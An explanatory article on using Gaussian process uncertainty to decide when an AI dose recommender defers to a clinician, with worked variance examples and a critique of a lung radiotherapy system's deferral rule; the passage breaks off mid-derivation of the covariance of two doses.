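# Using Gaussian process uncertainty to decide when an AI dose recommender should defer to a clinician, and where the rule fails

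## What are a dose recommender, a Gaussian process and a deferral rule?

A dose recommender is a computer model that suggests how much of a drug, or how much radiation, a particular patient should receive. The suggestion may be wrong, so some designers add a deferral rule, which determines for each case whether to use the recommended dose or let the clinician choose. A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model that suits this purpose because it gives a variance with each prediction. The variance measures uncertainty and grows as a case becomes less like the data used to fit the model. The rule keeps the AI's dose when the variance is small and defers to the clinician when it is large. A system for lung radiotherapy uses a GP to choose between the AI's dose and the physician's, and the idea might also apply to general-purpose AI models whose work a person can review.

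### Dose recommenders and the missing outcome

Dosing is hardest for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, meaning that the effective dose is close to the harmful one. Warfarin, which slows blood clotting, is the classic example, and tacrolimus, which keeps the body from rejecting a transplanted organ, is another. Doctors usually start with a standard dose and adjust it as blood test results come back. Until then, the patient may get too little or too much.

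A dose recommender is meant to bring the first dose closer to what the patient needs. It uses what the hospital knows about the patient, such as age, weight, kidney function and other medicines, and often genes as well. In *Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?*, Alaqab, Alfaqeeh and colleagues (2026) reviewed sixteen studies of AI dosing for drugs of this kind and found that variants of the genes CYP2C9 and VKORC1 were consistently important predictors for warfarin. Some models give a dose in milligrams. Others predict the quantity that the dose should control, such as the concentration of tacrolimus in the blood, and the clinician works out the dose from that prediction.

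A model can learn the dose on which past patients eventually settled, and so reproduce past practice. Or it can learn how the outcome depends on the patient and the dose together, then search for the dose with the best predicted outcome. *Gaussian Processes for Individualized Continuous Treatment Rule Estimation* (Shvechikov and Riabenko, 2017) takes the second approach with a GP, favouring treatments with a high predicted outcome and low variance. CURATE.AI, which physicians tried in outpatients with high blood pressure or diabetes, uses much simpler mathematics. According to *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes*, it fits a quadratic equation to each patient's own responses and uses the resulting profile to recommend a dose.

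A model of outcomes uses each past patient's recorded characteristics, dose and subsequent outcome. If a patient took 5 mg of warfarin a day and bled, no record can show whether the patient would also have bled on 4 mg. A biopsy can reveal a wrong diagnosis, but no later test can show that a dose was wrong by 20%. Statisticians call the results a patient would have under each possible dose "potential outcomes", and only one of them ever happens. This is known as the fundamental problem of causal inference (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025, *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*).

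A recommender is hard to check against hospital records because, when its dose differs from the one the patient received, the records don't show what its dose would have done. *Learning Counterfactual Representations for Estimating Individual Dose-Response Curves* (2019) scores a model by the gap between its estimated curve of outcome against dose and the true curve, over the whole range of doses. Such a score requires simulated patients, because nobody knows a real patient's true curve. Of the sixteen studies that Alaqab and colleagues reviewed, twelve used existing records, and the usual measure was predictive accuracy, such as the share of predictions within 20% of the target dose. Alaqab and colleagues point out that a good score on such a measure does not necessarily mean fewer bleeds or fewer rejected organs.

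Records can also mislead about the outcomes they do contain, because doctors do not choose doses at random. Gutman and colleagues studied patients with acute heart failure whose kidneys began to fail in hospital. For these patients, the right dose of diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed fluid) is uncertain. If doctors give more of the drug to patients who look worse, and nobody records how the patients look, the higher dose will appear more harmful than it is. This bias is called hidden confounding, and it arises when an unrecorded factor influences both the dose and the outcome. Gutman and colleagues stress that no test on the data can rule it out, and it can persist however many patients one adds.

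### The Gaussian process and its kernel

The method's best-known roots are in geostatistics, where it is called kriging after D. G. Krige, a South African mining engineer who estimated the gold content of ore from a few boreholes. Statisticians gradually realized that the same calculation works for inputs other than positions on a map, and machine-learning researchers adopted it in the 1990s.

In dosing, a case is a patient's recorded characteristics together with a dose. If x is a case, f(x) is the expected outcome there. The function f is unknown, and a GP is a probability distribution over the functions that it might be. *Regression*, a chapter by Rasmussen and Williams (2006) that remains the standard reference, defines a GP as a distribution in which the values of f at any finite set of cases follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. Fitting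 a GP is like drawing many curves at random from the distribution and discarding those that disagree with the recorded outcomes. The remaining curves run close together where past cases are dense and spread apart where there are none.

A mean function and a kernel determine the distribution before any data come in. Most users set the mean function to zero, which *Gaussian Processes for Regression* (Broderick, 2026) gives as the common default in software. When outcomes are measured as differences from the average patient, a mean of zero predicts an average outcome until the data change that prediction. The kernel is a function that specifies how strongly the outcomes of two cases are expected to be related, given how similar their inputs are, and nearly everything that matters for deferral depends on it.

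The most familiar choice is the squared exponential kernel:

kernel value = s² exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance between the two cases and s² is the prior variance, the uncertainty about f before any data. The length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two cases can be and still count as similar. With s² = 1, the kernel value is 0.61 for two cases one length-scale apart and 0.01 at three length-scales, where the outcome of one case gives almost no information about the other. Modellers often give each input its own length-scale because inputs such as age and kidney function have different units. An input with a very long length-scale hardly affects the distance.

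The length-scales, the prior variance and the noise variance (the scatter of outcomes among identical cases) are the model's hyperparameters. Users seldom know them in advance, so they estimate them from the same data, usually by picking the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outcomes given those values. The choice greatly affects the stated uncertainty. Rasmussen and Williams demonstrated this by generating points from a GP with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then making predictions from those points under different length-scales. With a length-scale of 0.3, the best-fitting noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005 and the error bars widened rapidly away from each point. With a length-scale of 3, it rose to 0.89 and the curve flattened. The marginal likelihood clearly favoured the true values in that example.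 But ordinary practice, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it, is to fit the hyperparameters first and then compute a 95% interval as if the fitted values were correct, so the interval leaves out any uncertainty about the length-scale.

Given the hyperparameters, the prediction for a new case has an exact formula. Let k be the list of kernel values between the new case and each past case, K the square table of kernel values between every pair of past cases, y the list of past outcomes, σ² the noise variance and I the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then:

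posterior mean = kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

posterior variance = s² − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of past outcomes. The list k gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one. The inverted matrix corrects for overlap among the past cases, which K records, because ten nearly identical patients provide less information than ten different ones. Adding σ² along the diagonal reduces the influence of any single outcome, since part of that outcome was chance.

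The posterior variance is the GP's uncertainty about the underlying function at the new case. It equals the prior variance s² minus a term for the information from past cases. With the hyperparameters fixed, an extra past case can lower the variance or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. For a patient unlike anyone in the data, every entry of k is close to zero, so the subtracted term nearly vanishes and the variance returns close to s². The mean also returns close to zero, so the patient gets the prediction for an average patient. That prediction may be very poor, and the large variance is the only sign of this.

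### One past patient

The smallest example has one past patient, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and a squared exponential kernel. The table K contains one number, 1, and adding the noise variance makes it 1.1. The posterior variance at a new case is 1 − k²/1.1, where k is the kernel value between the new case and the past patient.

For a new case with identical inputs, k is 1 and the variance is 1 − 1/1.1, or 0.09. One length-scale away, k is 0.61, its square is 0.37, and the variance is 0.67. Two length-scales away, the variance is 0.98, so the past patient's data give the model almost no information about the new case. The table also gives the posterior mean, assuming the past patient's outcome was 2 units above average, and the predictive variance, which is the posterior variance plus the noise variance.

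| Distance from the past patient | Kernel value | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same inputs | 1.00 | 1.82 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| One length-scale | 0.61 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Two length-scales | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.08 |

If the past patient's outcome were instead 2 units below average, every entry in the column of means would change sign, but both columns of variances would stay the same. With fixed hyperparameters, the variance depends on where past cases lie but not on their outcomes y, which appear only in the formula for the mean.

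If a second patient has the same inputs as the first, but one outcome is 2 above average and the other is 2 below, the GP's posterior variance at those inputs still falls from 0.09 to 0.05, just as it would if the outcomes had agreed. A clinician who saw these opposite responses would instead become less confident about the next such patient.

Refitting the hyperparameters makes the variance depend partly on outcomes again. Pion and Vazquez (2024), in *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction*, give this as the reason for estimating them from data. Two patients with contradictory outcomes would raise the estimated noise or shorten the length-scale. In the standard model, though, each of these is a single number for the whole population, so unexpected outcomes among elderly patients with poor kidney function also change the stated uncertainty for young, healthy patients.

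The difference between the last two columns of the table matters as much as the difference between the rows. More data near the case in question would shrink the posterior variance but not the noise variance. With ten past patients at the same inputs, the posterior variance there falls to 0.01 but the predictive variance only to 0.11, because the eleventh patient will vary around the average like the others. Machine-learning writers call uncertainty that more data could reduce "epistemic" and the remainder "aleatoric". *CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026), a design framework for clinical AI, attaches different actions to the two. When epistemic uncertainty is high and a test result is missing, the system requests the test. When only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it reports to the clinician that further testing will not help.

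The noise variance is irreducible only for the inputs the model currently uses. Some of the variation among patients with identical records comes from factors that the hospital could have measured but did not. Recording a relevant gene, for example, can let the model predict some of what it had treated as noise.

### Deferring above a threshold

The simplest deferral rule computes the posterior variance for a case, which consists of the patient and the AI's recommended dose. If the variance is above a set threshold, the clinician decides; otherwise, the recommendation stands. In the one-patient example, a threshold of 0.5 lets the recommendation stand for cases within about 0.77 length-scales of the past patient and defers all others. Because the dose is part of the case, the rule can also defer for an ordinary patient if the AI recommends a dose that no similar patient has received.

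The idea of letting a model decline to predict is much older than its use with GPs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces it back to work from 1970 and separates two reasons for declining. A model makes a novelty rejection when the case is too unlike the training data, and an ambiguity rejection when it cannot recover the right relationship in that region, because outcomes there are scattered or the model has the wrong form. A threshold on posterior variance is a rule for novelty rejection. The paper notes that a filter separate from the predictor can typically make only novelty rejections, because it can use only the new case's similarity to the training cases. The GP variance comes from the same model as the prediction, but with fixed hyperparameters it is based on no more information than that.

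Other clinical AI systems use similar threshold rules with different measures of uncertainty. The diagnostic system in *CLIN-LLM* flags a case for expert review when its uncertainty score passes a threshold. It flagged about 18% of test cases. The framework of Gutman and colleagues instead allows a recommender to defer when the range of plausible treatment effects includes both benefit and harm. This test doesn't depend only on how unfamiliar the patient is, so the recommender may defer on a familiar patient, or give a recommendation for an unfamiliar one if the effect is large enough.

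Much of the appeal of the posterior-variance rule is that it doesn't require knowing how the new patient would respond, so the hospital can apply it before anyone receives a dose. The variance is also available as soon as the GP has been fitted. The rule resembles good clinical practice too. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) compare a model that abstains to a physician who consults colleagues about an unusual case. A sceptical clinician can also check the grounds for a deferral by looking at how far the nearest past cases are from the new one.

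### Terms for judging the rule

The acceptance rate is the share of cases in which the AI's recommendation stands. Much of the literature, including *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), calls this "coverage", which is easily confused with interval coverage, a different measure. Neither the acceptance rate nor the errors among accepted cases mean much alone. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports both the acceptance rate and how much a deferral rule reduces the number of accepted errors compared with accepting every case. Deferring a random half of cases would halve that number on average. Counting errors also requires a known right answer, which a diagnosis may have but a dose usually doesn't.

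Interval coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. A GP user typically takes the posterior mean plus or minus two predictive standard deviations (square roots of the predictive variance) as a 95% interval for a new patient's outcome. For a new patient one length-scale from the single past patient in the table, that interval runs from −0.65 to 2.85. Calibration is agreement between stated uncertainty and observed error, so 95% intervals should contain the true value about 95 times in 100.

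A model can be calibrated on average and still be overconfident for some patients. Suppose its 95% intervals contain the true value 99% of the time for a common type of patient, who make up nine in ten, but only 59% of the time for the rest. Overall coverage is 95%, so the model counts as calibrated. Kompa and colleagues compare this to the difference between the average survival rate for a cancer and the rate for one particular patient. A deferral rule has to work for individual patients, especially uncommon ones.

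Input shift and response shift can both occur after a hospital installs the model. Input shift means that new cases have different characteristics from the cases used to fit the model, as when a clinic that has treated only adults begins to treat children. If age is among the inputs and its length-scale is not too long, the posterior variance rises for the children and the rule defers. Response shift means that cases with the same recorded characteristics now respond differently, for example because the manufacturer has changed the tablet so that the body absorbs the drug faster. Since the recorded characteristics are the same as before, every kernel value is also the same, and the rule keeps accepting the doses it accepted before the change.

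## How does the lung radiotherapy system choose between the AI's dose and the physician's?

Clinicians often hesitate to rely on neural networks that predict radiotherapy outcomes. One reason, according to *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures* (2026), is that they cannot easily tell how a network will behave for patients unlike those in its training data. Sun, Niraula and colleagues (2022), in *Precision Radiotherapy via Information Integration of Expert Human Knowledge and AI Recommendation*, added GPs to such networks to measure their uncertainty. Their system predicts the same patient's outcome under the AI's dose and under the physician's. It selects the AI's dose only if a statistical test finds that dose's predicted outcome better, so the choice does not depend simply on whether the variance passes a threshold.

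### One dose left to adjust

The system is for non-small cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer. *Quantum deep reinforcement learning for clinical decision support in oncology* (Niraula, Jamaluddin and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, gives the typical treatment as 60 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation) in 30 daily sessions, called fractions, over six weeks. Sun and colleagues used data from a University of Michigan trial and divided the treatment into three stages. Physicians give 2 Gy per fraction in the first two stages, then set the dose per fraction for the third after seeing how the patient has responded. The system advises only on the third-stage dose.

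Two outcomes matter, and each either happens or doesn't. One is local control, which means that the treatment has stopped the tumour at its original site. The other is radiation pneumonitis of grade 2 or higher, an inflammation of the lung. More radiation makes both more likely, so the best dose is a compromise. The system expresses the compromise as a reward. If C is the probability of control and I the probability of inflammation, then:

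reward = 3.281 − 10 × [(1 − C)⁸ + (I/0.57)⁸]^(1/8)

Because of the eighth powers, the reward depends almost entirely on whichever is larger, the chance of failing to control the tumour or the chance of inflammation divided by 0.57. A 100% chance of tumour control with no chance of inflammation would score 3.281. The reward is zero at 70% control and 17.2% inflammation, the limits that Niraula and colleagues used in 2021 for a clinically desirable outcome.

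Suppose the physician's dose would give a 65% chance of control and a 15% chance of inflammation, while the AI's higher dose would give 75% and 20%. Both doses have a reward of −0.26, so a ten-point gain in control offsets a rise of about five points in inflammation. This trade-off changes a lot when one risk is much larger than the other. At 30% inflammation, raising control from 75% to 95% adds only 0.002 to the reward, although most patients would surely care about that gain.

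The AI finds its dose by deep Q-learning, in which a network learns a value for each possible dose by trying doses on a simulated patient. *Reinforcement Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Fractioning Automation* describes a predecessor by Tseng and colleagues, who trained on data from 114 lung cancer patients and added artificial patients. When only one decision is left, the AI simply chooses the dose with the highest predicted reward.

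### Predicting the patient's state

The trial data include measurements of each patient during treatment, but only the outcomes at the end. The system therefore first predicts the patient's state at the end of treatment from the last measurements and the proposed dose, and then predicts the two outcomes from that state.

A neural network makes the first prediction, and a GP corrects it. The idea comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan, who in 2001 published a method for computer models of physical systems. They treated reality as the model's output plus an unknown discrepancy, and gave the discrepancy a GP. Sun and colleagues put the neural network in the place of the physical model:

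next state = network's prediction + GP correction

Each variable in the patient's state has its own GP, with a mean of zero and a squared exponential kernel. The kernel has a separate length-scale for every input, including the dose. If the network predicted too low a value for similar past patients, the GP raises the prediction for the new one. For a patient unlike any in the data, the correction is close to zero, so the network's prediction barely changes, but the reported uncertainty is larger.

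The data contain little information about the effect of dose in this step. The model learns from the changes between the first and second stages and between the second and third, and Sun and colleagues report that physicians fixed the dose at 2 Gy per fraction throughout that time. The actual doses probably varied somewhat. *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making* (Niraula, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that patients in the trial received the equivalent of roughly 50 Gy over the first two-thirds of treatment, more than the 40 Gy that twenty fractions of 2 Gy would deliver.

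If every training dose really had been 2 Gy, the marginal likelihood would be the same for any dose length-scale. That length-scale determines how quickly the variance grows as the dose moves away from 2 Gy, so the stated uncertainty about the other doses the system is meant to compare would depend on an arbitrary setting. ARCliDS, the team's later system, replaced the network in this step with a formula from radiation biology, after Niraula and colleagues found that networks did not always predict a higher absorbed dose when the dose per fraction went up.

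### From the state to the outcome

The second step uses two more GPs, one for control and one for inflammation. A GP can take any value, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so each GP models the logit of the probability, ln(p/(1 − p)). A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, a logit of 1 to 73% and a logit of −1 to 27%.

The data include whether each patient's tumour came under control and whether the lungs became inflamed, but not the underlying logits, so the exact formulas for the posterior mean and variance no longer apply. Sun and colleagues instead use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable logits given the outcomes and fits a Gaussian distribution around them.

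For both the AI's dose and the physician's, the system then has a mean and a standard deviation for the probability of control and for the probability of inflammation. For each dose, it draws many random pairs of control and inflammation probabilities from these distributions and converts each pair into a reward. A Student's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, checks whether the simulated rewards for the AI's dose are significantly greater. If the p-value is below 0.05, the system selects the AI's dose. Otherwise it recommends that the physician keep the original prescription. The p-value depends partly on the number of draws, which is unrelated to the patient.

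The system also shows physicians the intervals for the two probabilities under the AI's dose. Sun and colleagues advise physicians to keep their own prescription when these intervals are wide. They do not specify how wide the intervals must be, or what a physician should do if an interval is wide but the p-value is below 0.05.

Making the physician's dose the default is the best part of the design. The system chooses the AI's dose only if the model predicts a significant advantage over the dose a physician has already judged suitable for the same patient. Otherwise, the patient gets the treatment they would have had without the AI. A system that always followed the highest predicted reward would change the prescription for any advantage, however small or doubtful. Comparing the two doses is also more useful to a physician than a threshold on posterior variance, because a dose can have a small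 variance and still be worse than the one the physician had in mind.

### The results for 67 patients

Sun and colleagues applied the system to 67 patients from the trial. They used a Bayesian network, a model of which variables depend directly on which others, to select 12 of 250 candidate variables: four immune signalling proteins, three measurements from PET scans, the radiation absorbed by the tumour and by the lungs, and three gene variants. They also capped every variable at its 70th percentile, so that an extreme patient is only moderately unusual as measured by the kernel.

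Three of the 12 variables are genes and don't change during treatment. For the other nine, the paper compares the network's squared error before and after the GP correction, using cross-validation, which tests a model on cases not used to fit it. The table shows six of the nine. The fourth column gives the percentage change calculated from the two errors, and the last column gives the paper's own figure for "relative improvement".

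| Variable | Network's error | Error with the GP | Change in error | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-10 (blood protein) | 0.000038 | 0.000002 | −95% | 90% |
| IL-4 (blood protein) | 0.000287 | 0.000110 | −62% | 72% |
| IL-10 (blood protein) | 0.000750 | 0.000691 | −8% | 64% |
| Tumour volume on PET | 0.010464 | 0.009343 | −11% | 45% |
| PET texture, zone-size variance | 0.001932 | 0.002155 | +12% | 21% |
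| PET texture, low grey-level emphasis | 0.014043 | 0.016114 | +15% | 32% |

The last column shows a positive "improvement" for the two PET texture measurements, even though the GP made their predictions worse. This is because the column's formula divides the squared distance between the GP's and the network's predictions by the network's squared error, so it measures how far the GP moved the prediction, not whether it moved it in the right direction. Sun and colleagues accept that the GP did not significantly improve accuracy at this step, and value it for the intervals it provides. But they do not report how often those intervals contain the true value, so the results do not show whether the intervals are the right width.

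The paper reports cross-entropy for the outcome predictions, which is the sum over patients of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each patient's actual outcome. Lower values are better. The GP reduced cross-entropy from 35.32 to 33.58 for tumor control and from 52.19 to 44.76 for inflammation.

The models' scores can be compared with the scores from predicting the average rate for every patient. Of the 67 patients, 47 had local control and 16 developed inflammation. If the published figures are sums of natural logarithms, as is usual, predicting a 70% chance of control for everyone scores 40.8, which is worse than the GP's score. Predicting a 24% chance of inflammation for everyone scores 36.8, which is much better than the GP's 44.76. The network's 52.19 is worse than the 46.4 from giving every patient a 50% chance. The inflammation model is half of the reward formula,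 and on these figures a physician would have predicted inflammation better by using the trial average.

The paper illustrates the choice with two patients. For one, the AI recommended a higher dose than the physician had prescribed. The model predicted better control with similar inflammation, the p-value was 0, and the system selected the AI's dose. For the other, the predicted outcome of the AI's dose was very uncertain, and Sun and colleagues recommend the physician's dose. They give no p-value for this patient, so the recommendation appears to be based on the width of the interval.

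The system selected the AI's dose for 35 of the 67 patients (52%). All 35 had received only the physician's dose, so their outcomes can't show whether the AI's dose would have been better.

The 35 selections also concern patients whose outcomes had already been used to fit the model. If a patient's tumour was not controlled, fitting the GP to that outcome lowers the predicted chance of control at the physician's dose, which makes a different dose look better. A new patient has no outcome yet, so the system might select the AI's dose more or less often. The search for the AI's dose adds another bias. It picks the dose with the highest predicted reward, and a prediction may be the highest partly because it is too high. The GP can correct such an error only if the data contain similar cases.

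A partial check was possible, like the one Niraula and colleagues used for ARCliDS. They compared each recommendation with the dose given and the outcome that followed. If the patient's tumour was not controlled and the lungs stayed healthy, they counted a higher recommended dose as good. If the tumour was controlled but the lungs became inflamed, they counted a lower one as good. This method assumes that more radiation makes both tumour control and lung inflammation more likely, and it shows only whether the change was in the right direction. Even so, it would have been informative to know how many of the 35 patients had a poor outcome on the physician's dose, which Sun and colleagues do not report.

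They also didn't test their rule on patients from another trial. The group did test its 2021 system, which has no GP, on outside patients. In a similar check, Niraula and colleagues rated 58% to 61% of that system's recommendations as good for the 67 training patients, depending on the version, but 41% to 45% for 174 patients from elsewhere. The share of the physicians' own doses rated good also fell, from 49% to 26%, so the second group had worse outcomes, which explains at least part of the drop. But the share of bad recommendations rose from under 20% to more than 40%, and the GP rule, which had an acceptance rate of 52% on its own training patients, could easily do worse on new ones.

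To help physicians learn from the results, Sun and colleagues fitted another GP to the difference between the AI's dose and the physician's, using the radiation absorbed by the tumour and by the lungs as inputs. The resulting map suggests that physicians were generally too cautious. It recommends higher doses when the tumour has absorbed little radiation and lower doses when it has absorbed a lot. The map uses only the 35 patients for whom the test favoured the AI's dose. Leaving out the other 32, for whom the test gave no good reason to change the prescription, probably exaggerates how much physicians should adjust.

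The team's later system, ARCliDS, instead trains several copies of the same model and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) used ARCliDS, not the GP rule, to study how clinicians respond to AI advice.

### A patient unlike any other

A deferral rule matters most for an unfamiliar patient, and the prior variance limits how much uncertainty the system can assign to that patient's predicted outcomes. Sun and colleagues used a grid search to set the precision of both outcome GPs to 4. Precision is one divided by the prior variance, so the prior variance is 0.25 and the prior standard deviation is 0.5 on the logit scale.

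If the predicted state at the end of treatment is far from that of every past patient, the mean logit returns to 0, a probability of 50%, and the logit's standard deviation rises to its maximum of 0.5. Two standard deviations either side of the mean give logits from −1 to 1, or probabilities from about 27% to 73%. The system converts the standard deviation to the probability scale by an approximation, which gives 25% to 75%.

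That is a narrow range for a patient about whom the model has no relevant data, and it excludes even the trial's average inflammation rate of 24%. A prior standard deviation of 2 would have given a range of 2% to 98%, which better reflects the lack of data. The prior mean also corresponds to an inflammation rate of 50%, about twice the actual rate, which may be why the model's cross-entropy for inflammation was so poor.

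A small prior variance also makes the model slow to learn. Suppose the data contain one past patient with the same predicted state, whose tumour was controlled. With a precision of 4, the predicted chance of control rises only from 50% to 53%, and the standard formula for the Laplace approximation gives a range of 30% to 75%, which is as wide as the range for a patient unlike any other. Ten such patients, all with controlled tumours, would raise the prediction to 69%, with a range of 49% to 83%.

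The formula that Sun and colleagues print gives a different range because it treats the estimated logits as exact measurements. It leaves out the term that allows for how little can be learned about a probability from a single yes-or-no outcome. For the patient with one identical predecessor, the printed variance is zero, so the model would give a 53% chance of control with no uncertainty. The variance is also zero for every training patient at the physician's dose. The paper's plots do show confidence regions for the predictions, so the software may include a term that the formula lacks.

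The effect on the choice of dose depends on which states the two doses lead to. If both lead to unfamiliar states, each has a 50% chance of control, a 50% chance of inflammation, and a reward of about −5.5. The test will usually find no difference, so the physician's dose stands, as it should. If only the AI's dose leads to an unfamiliar state, its reward is still about −5.5, whereas the trial's average rates of control and inflammation give a reward of −0.9, so the physician's dose will usually stand then too.

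But the protection fails for the patients at greatest risk. If the model predicts a 60% chance of inflammation under the physician's dose, the reward for that dose is at most −7.2. An AI dose that leads to a patient state entirely unlike the model's training data scores higher, at −5.5, so the test can select it even though the model has no evidence about its effects.

The system predicts the outcome from the end state predicted in the first step. For an unusual patient, that predicted state comes almost entirely from the network and may happen to resemble the end states of many past patients. The only remaining sign that the patient is unusual is then the variance of the predicted state, which ought to widen the interval for the outcome.

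According to the printed equations, it makes the interval narrower. To allow for uncertainty about the state, Sun and colleagues multiply the kernel by a factor for each variable:

1 / (1 + 4βσ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the predicted variable and β equals 1/(2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length-scale. The factor is 1 when the predicted state has no uncertainty and approaches 0 as the uncertainty grows. Reducing the kernel value between the new patient and past patients in this way makes sense, because past patients should influence the prediction less when the new patient's state is uncertain. (Averaging the kernel over errors in both states actually gives the square root of this factor.) But the paper also applies the factor to the prior variance, which the posterior variance can never exceed.

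Suppose 4βσ² is 0.1 for each of the nine variables that change during treatment. The nine factors multiply to 0.42, which reduces the prior variance from 0.25 to 0.11. The range for a patient far from all the data then narrows from 27–73% to 34–66%. If the prior variance were unchanged, that patient's range would stay at 27–73%, and the range for patients closer to the data would widen as the state became less certain.

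This may be a misprint. The equations come from a preprint with other errors, including a likelihood that has a determinant where its logarithm belongs. Sun and colleagues published the journal version in *Computer Methods and Programs in Biomedicine* in June 2022 with an almost identical abstract, which doesn't show whether they corrected the formula. If the software follows the printed version, uncertainty about a patient's state weakens both of the system's safeguards. The physician sees a narrower interval than the evidence supports, and the simulated rewards vary less, so a difference in the AI's favour more easily reaches a p-value below 0.05.

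## Which quantity should trigger deferral, and at what threshold?

The lung radiotherapy system uses a p-value to choose between two doses. A deferral rule could instead use the posterior variance, the predictive variance, the width of an interval, the probability that the AI's dose does serious harm, or the probability that it is better than the clinician's. These quantities often lead to different decisions about the same patient.

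The table shows three invented patients. Higher outcomes are better, and the advantage of the AI's dose is its outcome minus that of the clinician's dose. Serious harm means the AI's dose turns out worse than the clinician's by more than 0.5. Both doses have the same posterior variance, and the prior variance is 4.

| Patient | Posterior variance at each dose | Expected advantage | Standard deviation of the advantage | Chance that the AI's dose is better | Chance of serious harm |
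|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar past patients | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 54% | 0.5% |
| Few similar past patients, doses close together | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 87% | 1% |
| Few similar past patients, doses far apart | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 76% | 14% |

A threshold of 0.5 on the posterior variance accepts the AI's dose only for the patient with many predecessors, for whom the two doses are practically equivalent. It defers for the patient whose two doses are close together, although the AI's dose is probably better for that patient and very unlikely to do serious harm. A rule that requires an 80% chance of a better outcome defers for the first patient and accepts the AI's dose for the second. A 5% limit on the probability of serious harm defers only for the patient whose doses are far apart. A rule that picks the dose with the higher expected outcome uses the AI's dose for all three patients,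 and so does a t-test with 10,000 draws per dose.

The posterior variance does badly here because it describes one dose, while the decision is between two.

### Predictive variance and interval width

The predictive variance has the same limitation, and it also includes noise, which can mask changes in the posterior variance. Suppose the noise variance is 0.9, and the posterior variance is 0.02 for a familiar patient and 0.10 for a less familiar one. The posterior variance is five times as large for the second patient, but the predictive variance rises only from 0.92 to 1.00, and the predictive standard deviation rises by 4%. A 95% interval for the outcome widens from ±1.88 to ±1.96, which a clinician would hardly notice on a chart.

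An automatic rule doesn't have this difficulty if the noise is the same for everyone. Adding the same amount to every patient's posterior variance doesn't change their order, so with a noise variance of 0.90, a threshold of 0.95 on the predictive variance defers the same patients as a threshold of 0.05 on the posterior variance. The two rules differ only when the modelled noise varies between patients. A very familiar patient with a posterior variance of 0.01 and a noise variance of 1.00 has a predictive variance of 1.01. Any threshold on the predictive variance that defers the less familiar patient also defers this one, although more data of the same kind would barely improve the prediction.

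For an outcome with a Gaussian distribution, interval width adds no information beyond the standard deviation, because a 95% interval is always 3.92 standard deviations wide. For a probability, the width also depends on the prediction. The lung system's range of 27% to 73% for an unfamiliar patient would narrow to 88% to 98% if the mean logit were 3 instead of 0, with the same standard deviation. A limit of 20 percentage points would trigger deferral in the first case but not the second, though the GP is equally uncertain about both logits. That may be reasonable, since patients care about probabilities, not logits. But it also makes deferral less likely for any prediction close to 0 or 100%, including a wrong one.

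### Significance tests on simulated draws

A t-test compares the difference between two averages with the error from estimating them on a limited sample. Scarce patients limit the sample in a clinical trial, and a significant result is evidence about the treatment, whereas in a simulation the programmer can choose any sample size.

Suppose the simulated rewards for the AI's dose are 0.1 higher on average than those for the clinician's dose, and both sets of rewards have a standard deviation of 1. With n draws for each dose,

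t = 0.1 / √(2/n)

which is 0.7 for 100 draws and 7.1 for 10,000. The result goes from insignificant to overwhelming, while the probability that the AI's dose is better stays at 53%. The extra draws only locate the model's two averages more exactly. About 540 draws per dose are typically enough for a one-sided p-value of 0.05. A difference of 0.01 needs about 54,000, which an ordinary computer can produce in a fraction of a second.

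With enough draws, then, the test selects whichever dose has the higher average reward, however small the difference. Although the rule was designed to act on uncertainty, the GP's uncertainty can then affect the choice only by lowering the average reward somewhat, which happens because the lung system's reward formula is concave in the uncertain probabilities.

Modellers in other fields have made the same mistake. In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues describe a simulated rocky reef in which researchers compared three assumptions about how lobsters hunt. With about 24,000 runs, a significance test gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, but the researchers concluded from the plotted results that the choice of assumption made little difference. White and colleagues also object that the null hypothesis of such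 a test is false from the start, because the programmer built the difference into the model. Likewise, a dosing model will almost never predict exactly the same average reward for two different doses. White and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter and then measuring the difference.

*When is Enough Enough?* (Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman, 2026) repeats the warning and proposes adding runs until the variance of the outcome, relative to its mean, stabilises. This rule would work poorly for the advantage of one dose over another, because the mean advantage may be close to zero. The probability that the AI's dose is better is easier to handle. With 10,000 draws, an estimate of 53% has a standard error of half a percentage point, and more draws make the estimate more precise without pushing it towards 100%.

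### Comparing the two doses jointly

When outcomes come in pairs, Lofgren and colleagues add, the modeller should measure the variance of the difference itself, not the variance of each member of the pair. Two possible doses for one patient are such a pair. If the GP overestimates how well a frail patient will tolerate treatment, it will probably do so for both doses, and much of the error cancels in the comparison:

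variance of the advantage = variance at the AI's dose + variance at the clinician's dose − 2 × covariance

The GP already provides the covariance. Let a be the patient combined with the AI's dose and c the same patient combined with the clinician's dose. Then:

posterior covariance = k(a, c) − kₐᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_c

Here k(a, c) is the kernel value between the two, and kₐ and k_c are their lists of kernel values with the past cases.

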